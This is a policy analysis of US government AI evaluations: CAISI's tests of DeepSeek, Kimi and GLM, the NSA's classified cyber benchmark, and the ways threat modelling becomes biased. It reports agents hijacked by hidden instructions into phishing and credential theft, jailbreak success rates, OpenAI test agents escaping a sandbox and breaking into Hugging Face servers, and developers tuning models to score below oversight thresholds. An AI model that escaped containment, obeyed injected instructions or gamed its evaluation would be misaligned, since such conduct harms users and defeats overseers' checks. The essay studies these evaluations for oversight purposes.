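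Of the three older cases, this one applies most directly to AI, because developers bear the burden of safeguards through extra computing, slower releases and refused customers. The NRC's analysts wrote the first draft, so auditors could see what changed after the industry commented. But AI developers usually write the first draft of their scenarios, and that burden may influence a scenario before any official sees it.

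### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including some that were public and some that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* said that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

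The largest gaps in performance were in software engineering and cyber tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%, according to a table CAISI published that December. The security gaps were wider. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as managing email, by hiding malicious instructions in what they read. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow them as those built on leading US models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

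CAISI also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It asked them 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history and politics, as Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* and others reported. The headline result was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the US models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the underlying rates for V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for US models. An English-speaking user of V3.1 would therefore have seen about twice as many of these narratives as a user of a US model, but the number would still have been small.

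#### The case that the framing served trade policy

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department houses CAISI and also promotes American exports. The evaluation covered three models from one Chinese company, so it couldn't support a warning about all foreign AI, which includes French and Canadian models.

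Other officials had reached a political conclusion before CAISI published anything. In April 2025 *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee's leaders had also asked the White House to consider more export controls on chips that DeepSeek could use. In February the Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) had asked whether the new administration's response would be another form of technology protectionism.

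The most detailed attack on the evaluation itself came from Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without the usual refusals and so has an interest in open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the evaluation industrial policy presented as security research. He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce, left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and didn't test American models for American bias. He also points out that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware, and that running a downloaded DeepSeek model on one's own computer sends no data to China.

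Hartford is partly right. Testing only for Chinese state narratives can't show whether DeepSeek's models are more politically biased overall than American ones. The AI Action Plan's instructions to CAISI shaped the choice to test for those narratives. Hartford is also right to distinguish between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running the model elsewhere.

Hartford's other objections are weaker. CAISI did include an open model, gpt-oss, although adding Llama or Mistral would have made it easier to tell whether a problem was specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. Keeping benchmarks private protects the scores, as it does on NIST's AITE platform. An agent running on a user's own computer can still obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email and send the user's password to a criminal. His suggested test, watching for network traffic while the model runs,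 wouldn't reveal this weakness unless someone tried such an attack.

The cost comparison is easier to criticise. NIST states in its summary that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable US models, but it based this on one US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, costing 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. According to MEXC, DeepSeek had also just released newer models and cut its prices by more than half. If V3.1 cost $100 for a given task, GPT-5-mini would have cost $65, and a DeepSeek model at half the old price $50. CAISI can't be blamed for missing a price cut made so close to publication, but its conclusion was much less durable than it sounded.

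#### The defence of the measurements

The best defence of CAISI's evaluation is that evaluators can measure a weakness correctly even if a minister wants them to find one. Sources outside the US government also found problems. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a Chinese government-linked institute, rated nine of 15 Chinese models as medium risk in July 2025. Two of the 15 came from DeepSeek. The US security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Communist Party considers sensitive. Neither CAICT nor CrowdStrike used CAISI's tests, so their findings support its general concern but not its specific figures.

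The history of the evaluation also gives some reason to doubt that officials ordered it as propaganda. The former State Department official who wrote for Just Security saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. A department that wanted to use the results against DeepSeek would probably have published them sooner. But the delay shows that political officials could decide when the public saw a technical result.

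The measurements of jailbreaking and hijacking therefore look fairly sound, though the summary would have been more useful with the rates behind "12 times", which could describe an increase from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%. The main fault was in how the results were used, especially Lutnick's generalization from DeepSeek to all foreign AI. A smaller fault was in the choice of scenarios, since CAISI looked for only one government's propaganda.

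### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's later work is a fairer basis for judging whether it aimed to discredit Chinese models, because several of the later findings were favourable to them.

| Model and publication date | Capability compared with US models | Safeguards and security | Chinese state narratives echoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks done by agents | Not reported | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
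| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to a US model released six months earlier | Mixed | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well behind the best models in cyber | Did not prevent help with cyberattacks | Not reported |

The percentages for Kimi K2 Thinking can't be compared with those from September 2025, because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions.

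CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable US model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. It also explained how it had chosen GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model allowed by its rules on price and performance. It committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

The eight-month figure depends on a statistical model in which the chance of solving a task rises with the difference between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

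CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and the choice of subjects affects the result. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved only 46% of the abstract reasoning tasks, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. More mathematics benchmarks would probably have shown a smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models released only about two months earlier, but a company has an obvious incentive to choose tests on which it does well.

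The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, noting that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while an independent index showed a steady one. By July, CAISI and UK AISI were closer to agreement. UK AISI estimated that the gap had shrunk to about four months in some cases, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fit that estimate, since the model matched the cyber capabilities of a US model released four months earlier.

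In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop software attacks without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

The comparison of safeguards was somewhat uneven because CAISI tested the US models with their companies' extra filters on but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters Z.ai might add to its service. This is the right comparison for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but CAISI warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. CAISI also noted that resistance to jailbreaks matters less for an open model than for a closed one, because anyone running an open model can remove its refusals.

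*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK and US government agencies, describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had initial access. They added that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An honest account of a worst case should, like this one, give readers both the alarming result and the reasons it might not hold elsewhere.

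American politicians have continued to use CAISI's results and wider concern about Chinese AI to support their policies. Senator Budd (2026) credited CAISI with helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" when he asked the White House to let it keep publishing. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and recommended building an American alternative, while acknowledging that the United States had no competitive open model at the price and performance customers wanted. A government can reasonably want a domestic supplier for reasons of industry and dependence, but CAISI's jailbreak rates don't settle that argument.

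The Just Security article goes further and proposes using test results to decide which Chinese models American companies may host. It claims that CAISI has found alignment with the Communist Party "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking don't fit that description, because the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

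## Secret tests, and one agency as author and judge

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the test at the centre of current US policy on AI and hacking is classified, and the director of the NSA makes its most important judgement. Critics therefore can't argue with the test as they could with CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, which CAISI had published.

### The steps in section 3

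Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to build a system for testing AI models before release. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA's director, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The system has six steps:

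1. The departments develop a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They set a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
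5. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
6. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Developers decide whether to ask for a ruling, hand over a model or discuss partners, but the benchmark, the threshold and the NSA's determination don't require their consent.

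The wording of the third step is ambiguous. "Such a determination" follows a clause about determining the threshold, so on a literal reading the director decides only where the threshold lies. Most commentators assume that the director also decides which models have crossed it. The unpublished framework may resolve this.

Under the order, the 30 days end when other trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often described them as a period before public release. For example, a developer that planned to give its model to banks and hospitals on October 1 could give the government access from September 1. The public might not get it until November, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before its public release. An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, according to Breaking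 Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The criteria are narrow in that they concern only cyber capability, so they would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

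### How voluntary the system is

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. According to an article in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. The statement applies only to Section 3, so officials keep their other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export rules to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

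Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer can decline to join the program but can't stop the NSA from labeling its model as covered, Breaking Defense reported. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a bank or an insurer might treat the model differently if it learned of the label.

Secrecy also puts developers that stay out at a disadvantage. The hightechir newsletter's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that, because the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking the government. A developer that stays out also loses its say over which customers become trusted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

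The best evidence for that view comes from June, before the framework existed. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted under pressure from the administration, and that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". It is less clear whether developers feel the same pressure under the finished framework. A developer that publicly refused to take part and suffered no consequences would be good evidence that the system is voluntary, but no such case is public.

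### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the same report, adds that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that some people in the administration thought the order was assigning CAISI's existing work to a new group. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

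On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI. His main argument was that published findings help later researchers, including those at private testing organisations and AI companies (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

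The halt was partial. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, and in October it joined the NSA (2026) and other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for AI incidents. If officials make exceptions only for Chinese models, the public will learn about the faults of American models mostly from the companies that sell them, while the government reports the faults of Chinese models.

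By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press. Two former officials said the centre's officials had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since the centre could use extra funding to run more tests while publishing fewer of them.

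### The framework and the lawsuit

On August 3 an unnamed White House official announced that the framework was finished but would not describe its contents. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which cites an Axios report, the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. So three of the companies the framework covers had a chance to comment on the rules, while smaller competitors, customers and the public did not.

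Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that litigates over the limits of government power, had requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1 it sued four agencies that had produced no records. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the legal authority for the system and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold.

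The group also argued that secrecy hinders other people's safety work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Researchers working on such escapes still can't tell whether the government's review tests for them. The text of the order gives some reason to doubt that it does, because a benchmark of cyber capability measures whether a model can break into a server, not whether it will do so unasked.

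#### The government's reply

On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, with 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small site that covers AI incidents and lawsuits, describes the index that came with the reply:

| Record | Pages | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
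| The framework | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, privileged communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which partners the government had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

The earliest message about partners in the index predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were already choosing who could use a model before they had finished the rules. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that a company has a better chance of early access if it already buys from the developer. The only record the government identified on the system's legal authority is a draft of an executive order from May.

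The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, so it is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. Officials may have classified the framework since then, some passages may have been classified all along, or the official may have been wrong. A judge can examine the document in private and decide whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the question.

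The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and several incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Starting in January, a committee could subpoena the framework, and it might get an answer before the court does.

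### The case for secrecy

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. The case for doing so has four main premises:

1. Published test questions get into the training data of later models, whose scores then overstate their ability.
2. A detailed test may teach attackers a method that works.
3. A realistic test reveals what defenders can detect.
4. A developer that knows the threshold can adjust its model to finish just below it.

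All four are plausible, but they justify different amounts of secrecy. Keeping the questions secret hides the tasks and their solutions, while keeping the criteria secret also hides what the benchmark is supposed to measure, how the testers score it and what result makes a model covered.

#### Questions

Scale AI kept DualChem's questions private out of concern that they would end up in training data. That concern justifies hiding only the questions. Training a model on the statement "a covered model can take over a small company's network without human help" does not make it better at taking over a network.

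This reason for secrecy also expires once every new model solves a test, because memorising it then gives none of them an advantage. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

Publishing the questions could also teach attackers, depending on what the questions contain. A task that uses an unfixed software flaw could help a criminal the same day it is published, while one that uses a standard textbook technique would reveal very little. Attackers wouldn't learn the flaw or the technique from a general description of the benchmark.

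#### Criteria

Protecting defenders can justify hiding some of the criteria too. In the water-utility example, suppose a model passes only if it reaches the billing server without setting off a particular alarm. If officials published that rule, attackers would learn which alarm utilities rely on. Officials could instead write that the model must avoid "defences common at a utility of this size" and keep the list of alarms secret. The numerical threshold is even safer to publish, because an attacker can't learn anything from "60% of tasks" without the tasks.

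The best reason for hiding the criteria is that developers might otherwise aim for a score just below the threshold. Suppose a model is covered if it solves 60% of the tasks, and a developer's new model solves 64%. The developer could train it to fail a few of them, bringing the score down to 59%. The threshold has worked if this training really removed the ability, but if an attacker can restore it with a little further training, the model is as dangerous as before and no longer covered.

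But the developer can do this precisely only if it knows which tasks to fail, so keeping the questions secret already provides much of the protection. A developer that knows only the criteria would have to weaken the model's hacking ability in general, which would also make the model worse at finding and fixing flaws for customers.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which officials keep their red-team benchmarks classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether to expect a review. The screen would sometimes be wrong, because a small specialised model can be dangerous and a large general one harmless. But developers would know when to contact the government, and Congress could see roughly how many models the system was meant to cover.

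### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve has faced a similar choice for years with its stress tests of large banks. Every year it publishes a scenario for a hypothetical recession, in which unemployment might rise to 10%, and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. Those estimates help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed has long published each bank's results, but it described the models only in outline.

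The Fed had two reasons for keeping the models secret. A bank that knew them in full could change its investments to look safer without being safer, and banks might all adopt the Fed's view of risk and make the same mistakes. Suppose a model assumes that banks will lose 6% on all commercial property loans in a recession, when the true loss on hotel loans would be 10%. A bank that has seen the model could buy $10 billion of hotel loans, which pay more interest because they are riskier. The test would show a loss of $600 million, but in a real recession the bank would lose $1 billion.

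An outside economist who had seen the model could also have told the Fed that the hotel figure was wrong. Several bank trade associations made a related complaint in December 2024, when they sued the Fed for setting capital requirements with models the public had never had a chance to comment on.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress-test models in full and to invite comments on the models and scenarios before using them. Governor Michael Barr, who had previously led the Fed's bank supervision, dissented and warned that the changes would make the tests easier to game. In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave the capital requirements from the tests unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models. The Fed had moved towards accepting some risk of gaming in return for better models and more accountability.

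The comparison with AI is imperfect because a cyber task can help someone attack a network, whereas knowing how the Fed models hotel loans poses no comparable danger. Banks also have a stronger claim to see the models because the results legally bind them. But even when the Fed was most secretive, it published its scenarios and results. The US government publishes neither for its classified cyber benchmark, and it has also withheld the framework that explains how developers take part.

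The Fed can publish its scenario safely partly because it assesses banks on their balance sheets from a date before the scenario comes out, so they can't rearrange their investments in response. An AI tester could similarly collect a fixed copy of a developer's model before publishing that year's criteria. The developer could still prepare its next model for those criteria, so the tester would need new tasks each year.

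### Errors that nobody outside can find

Secret tests contain mistakes like any others, and even a few can change which models are covered. Suppose a rule covers models that score at least 60% on a classified benchmark of 200 tasks, but a programming error makes ten of the tasks impossible. A model that can solve 62% of the working tasks gets 118 right and scores 59%, so it isn't covered, although it would have been without the error.

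More reviewers make it more likely that someone notices an error. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting a given error, the chance that at least one of five independent reviewers finds it is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). With 50 reviewers, it is over 99.9%. Security clearance requirements keep the number of reviewers low, and colleagues at one agency may overlook the same errors because they had the same training.

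UK AISI gave a good example of the alternative on December 1, when it published its Zero Energy results. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not interrupted, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The institute also disclosed that it had accidentally started the models further inside the simulated network than it intended, although they still had no login details (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

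The result therefore shows only that the models can take over a network once they have a foothold, not that they can get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. If the NSA's benchmark contained the same mistake, a model might be covered because of an ability it had never shown. Its developer might not find out, because the order requires the government to share its assessments only "as appropriate".

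The institute also reported that the simulated network had no human defenders and that the models ran without their usual safeguards. Readers therefore did not need to see a solution to the test to judge how far the result applied to a real attack.

### The NSA as author and judge

The order makes errors harder to correct by giving the NSA several roles. The agency helps write the benchmark and has a leading part in the testing, and its director makes the determination. If the agency misjudges which attacks matter, the mistake can affect the tasks, the threshold and the verdict, and nobody who applies the test has a professional reason to question it.

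The NSA also has an interest in the outcome. It spies on foreign communications and protects US government systems, and powerful hacking tools are useful for both. The Congressional Research Service notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Under the framework, the government can get a covered model before most of the developer's customers do, so a lower threshold would give the NSA early access to more models. That doesn't prove the NSA has set the threshold too low, but outsiders can't rule it out while the threshold and the reasons for it are secret.

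In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The explanation may be innocent, since the agency has to examine a model to find out whether the order covers it. But the order provides for 30 days of access only to covered models. If "all" means the same access to every model, the threshold would no longer limit what the NSA receives.

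The best argument for having one agency both write the tests and judge the models is that few people have the skills. The specialists who know how skilled attackers work, and have the clearances to use that knowledge, mostly work for the NSA or a handful of similar agencies. Splitting them into separate teams for writing tests and judging models could leave both teams too small. The order also requires the NSA's director to consult CISA, the National Cyber Director and others, who may object to a bad threshold.

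But consultation is a weaker check than a second test. A CISA official who reads that a model scored 59% can't tell from the score that ten of the tasks were broken. CAISI could run its own tests on the same models, which it receives under its agreements with developers, and compare the results. Both agencies could see from a large difference that something was wrong, without publishing any tasks. However, the value of this check depends on CAISI being free to disagree, and an informal line of reporting to the White House makes that less certain. Proposals to use assessors from outside the government are meant to solve the same problem.

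### NIST's unpublished red-team exercise

Officials can keep a test from the public without classifying it. In October 2024 NIST, the parent agency of what is now CAISI, held a red-team exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days, AI researchers attacked several systems, including one of Meta's Llama models, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. Some attacks made the systems produce misinformation, and others made them leak personal data.

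NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told Wired, in an August 2025 article, that NIST had held back this and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they were right, no official had to order the staff to suppress the findings, because they acted on what they expected their next superiors to want.

The arguments for secrecy apply to only part of this report. A list of 139 successful attacks might have helped someone misuse the systems, at least until their developers fixed them. But the participants also used NIST's own framework for AI risks and found some of its categories too vaguely defined to be useful in practice. Publishing that finding would have alerted the framework's other users to the problem without helping attackers.

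In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for a hackathon in which academic researchers would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other faults. NIST had already held one, and the report on it would have been useful to the organisers.

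## Safeguards against biased threat modelling

Medical researchers, auditors and intelligence agencies have used most of the safeguards against a distorted threat model for decades, and the evidence for them comes mainly from those fields. Some of that evidence is good, but some is only plausible argument, and one of the best-known methods did badly when researchers tested it.

### A provenance record for each scenario

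Writing a provenance record for a scenario with 15 facts might take a day, which is little work compared with running 40 volunteers through a replica network. If the developer also keeps its rejected scenarios and the reason for each rejection, a reviewer can look for a pattern in what the developer left out.

The record mainly helps reviewers catch wrong estimates of how likely or severe an attack is. They can see, for example, whether three reports came from the same informant, or whether an analyst's "possibly" became "probably" in the second draft. GAO's auditors could tell from similar documents how the attack scenario for nuclear plants had changed, but not why.

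Secrecy makes a record harder to keep. An agency that can't name its sources to a company could give each one a code number, so that the developer can tell when several facts come from the same source. Companies may also fear that a detailed record will end up in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such a lawsuit might prefer to write less down.

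### Separate writers, testers and judges

Someone who wants a particular verdict has less control over it if separate teams write the test, run it and interpret the result. This separation mainly protects the threshold for judging the result. It also makes it harder for a tester who reports truthfully to steer a minister through the design of the test, because the team running the test doesn't choose the design. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* begins its advice on a new oversight body with a separation of functions.

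A field experiment in Gujarat, India, supports part of this. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

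The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment alone. A smoke reading can also be checked with a second instrument, but nobody can measure how many attackers will choose water utilities next year. The result therefore supports separating testers from those who pay them more strongly than it supports separating scenario writers from the people who run the scenarios.

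Having different people design tests and judge the results requires more staff, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects talent to be an oversight body's scarcest resource. An agency with six specialists might get most of the benefit by having one of them judge results without helping to design the tests.

### Criteria fixed before anyone sees the results

Before the test, a developer can give an outsider a dated document stating the threshold, the comparison group, the main outcome and what the developer will do if the result is borderline. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome this way before their laboratory trial with novices.

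Without such a document, a tester can search for a convenient result. Suppose a tester measures five unrelated outcomes that the model has no effect on, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Medicine offers a comparison. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed, including the standard of care that new drugs had to beat, but registration is a likely reason for much of the drop.

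Fixing criteria before a test removes some flexibility. If volunteers discover an attack that nobody planned for, the developer should report it as an unplanned finding. A threshold set in advance can also be biased. A month before the test, an official could persuade the developer to use 15 points instead of 25 without breaking any rule about timing.

### Rival teams

Two teams can write scenarios from the same evidence without seeing each other's work. This is one of the few methods that can reveal a missing scenario, because one team may think of something the other didn't.

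The overlap between the teams even gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one team writes 12 scenarios and the other writes 10, with six in common. Biologists who count fish by catching, marking and releasing them would estimate the total as:

total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different scenarios, so an estimated four are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams think independently and that every scenario is equally easy to think of. If both teams come from the same agency, their lists will overlap more and they will miss the same scenarios, so the estimate will be too low.

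So the choice of people matters more than having a second team. Team B, for instance, replaced the CIA's assumptions with its own. Appointing a devil's advocate is not a full substitute for including someone who really disagrees. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more original ideas when a member really disagreed than when a member only played the part. For cyber scenarios, a useful second team might include a utility's own engineers and a criminologist who doubts that many attackers will target water systems.

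Writing a second set of scenarios takes perhaps a few weeks of staff time. Running both sets takes far more, but a developer can reduce the work by testing only the scenarios on which the teams disagree.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts structured methods for resisting their own biases. In "analysis of competing hypotheses", developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, an analyst lists several explanations, marks which pieces of evidence fit each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks.

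The logic is sound. An official who treats the lack of attacks on water utilities as a sign of a well-hidden campaign should notice, when filling in the table, that it is also consistent with there being no campaign.

In experiments, the method has not reliably reduced bias:

- Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested it on professionals, half of whom had experience of intelligence analysis. Both groups showed confirmation bias, but the method reduced it only in the people without that experience.
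- Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of the steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.
- Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared newly trained analysts with untrained colleagues on a task with known correct probabilities. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones were slightly more accurate overall.

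Dhami and Mandel worked on both of the later studies, so the two are not fully independent. The tasks were also short, and a team that used the method for months might do better. But an agency shouldn't present a scenario as unbiased just because its analysts filled in such a table. The table is still useful as a record, since a critic can use it to find the row where the reasoning went wrong.

### Structured expert judgement

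Mandel and colleagues corrected each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged the answers of several analysts. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%.

For example, suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that criminals are behind a break-in, a 50% chance that a foreign service is, and a 30% chance that someone else is. These add up to 140%, so one simple correction is to divide each by 1.4, which gives about 43%, 36% and 21%. A developer could correct its experts' estimates of how often attackers will try something and how much harm they will do in the same way.

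The experts should answer separately before they discuss anything, so that a senior official's opinion doesn't become everyone's. Averaging then removes the errors that differ between experts, but not those they share. If each expert's estimate has a typical error of *s*, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average of *n* experts is:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

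If ten experts each have a typical error of 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because an agency gave all ten the same briefing, the average is off by about 15 points, and even a thousand experts would bring that down only to 14. Splitting the experts into two groups with different briefing material would be cheaper than recruiting more of them, and the difference between the groups' estimates would show how much the briefing mattered.

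The 61% figure comes from a task with known answers. Estimates of future biological attacks can't be checked against known answers, so the benefit there could be smaller.

### Outside reviewers with clearances

Reviewers from outside the responsible agency need security clearances to check a classified test. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to include independent research organisations and academics, alongside experts from leading companies, in its planned oversight of AI models. The group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) presented this as protection against abuse and "overt politicization".

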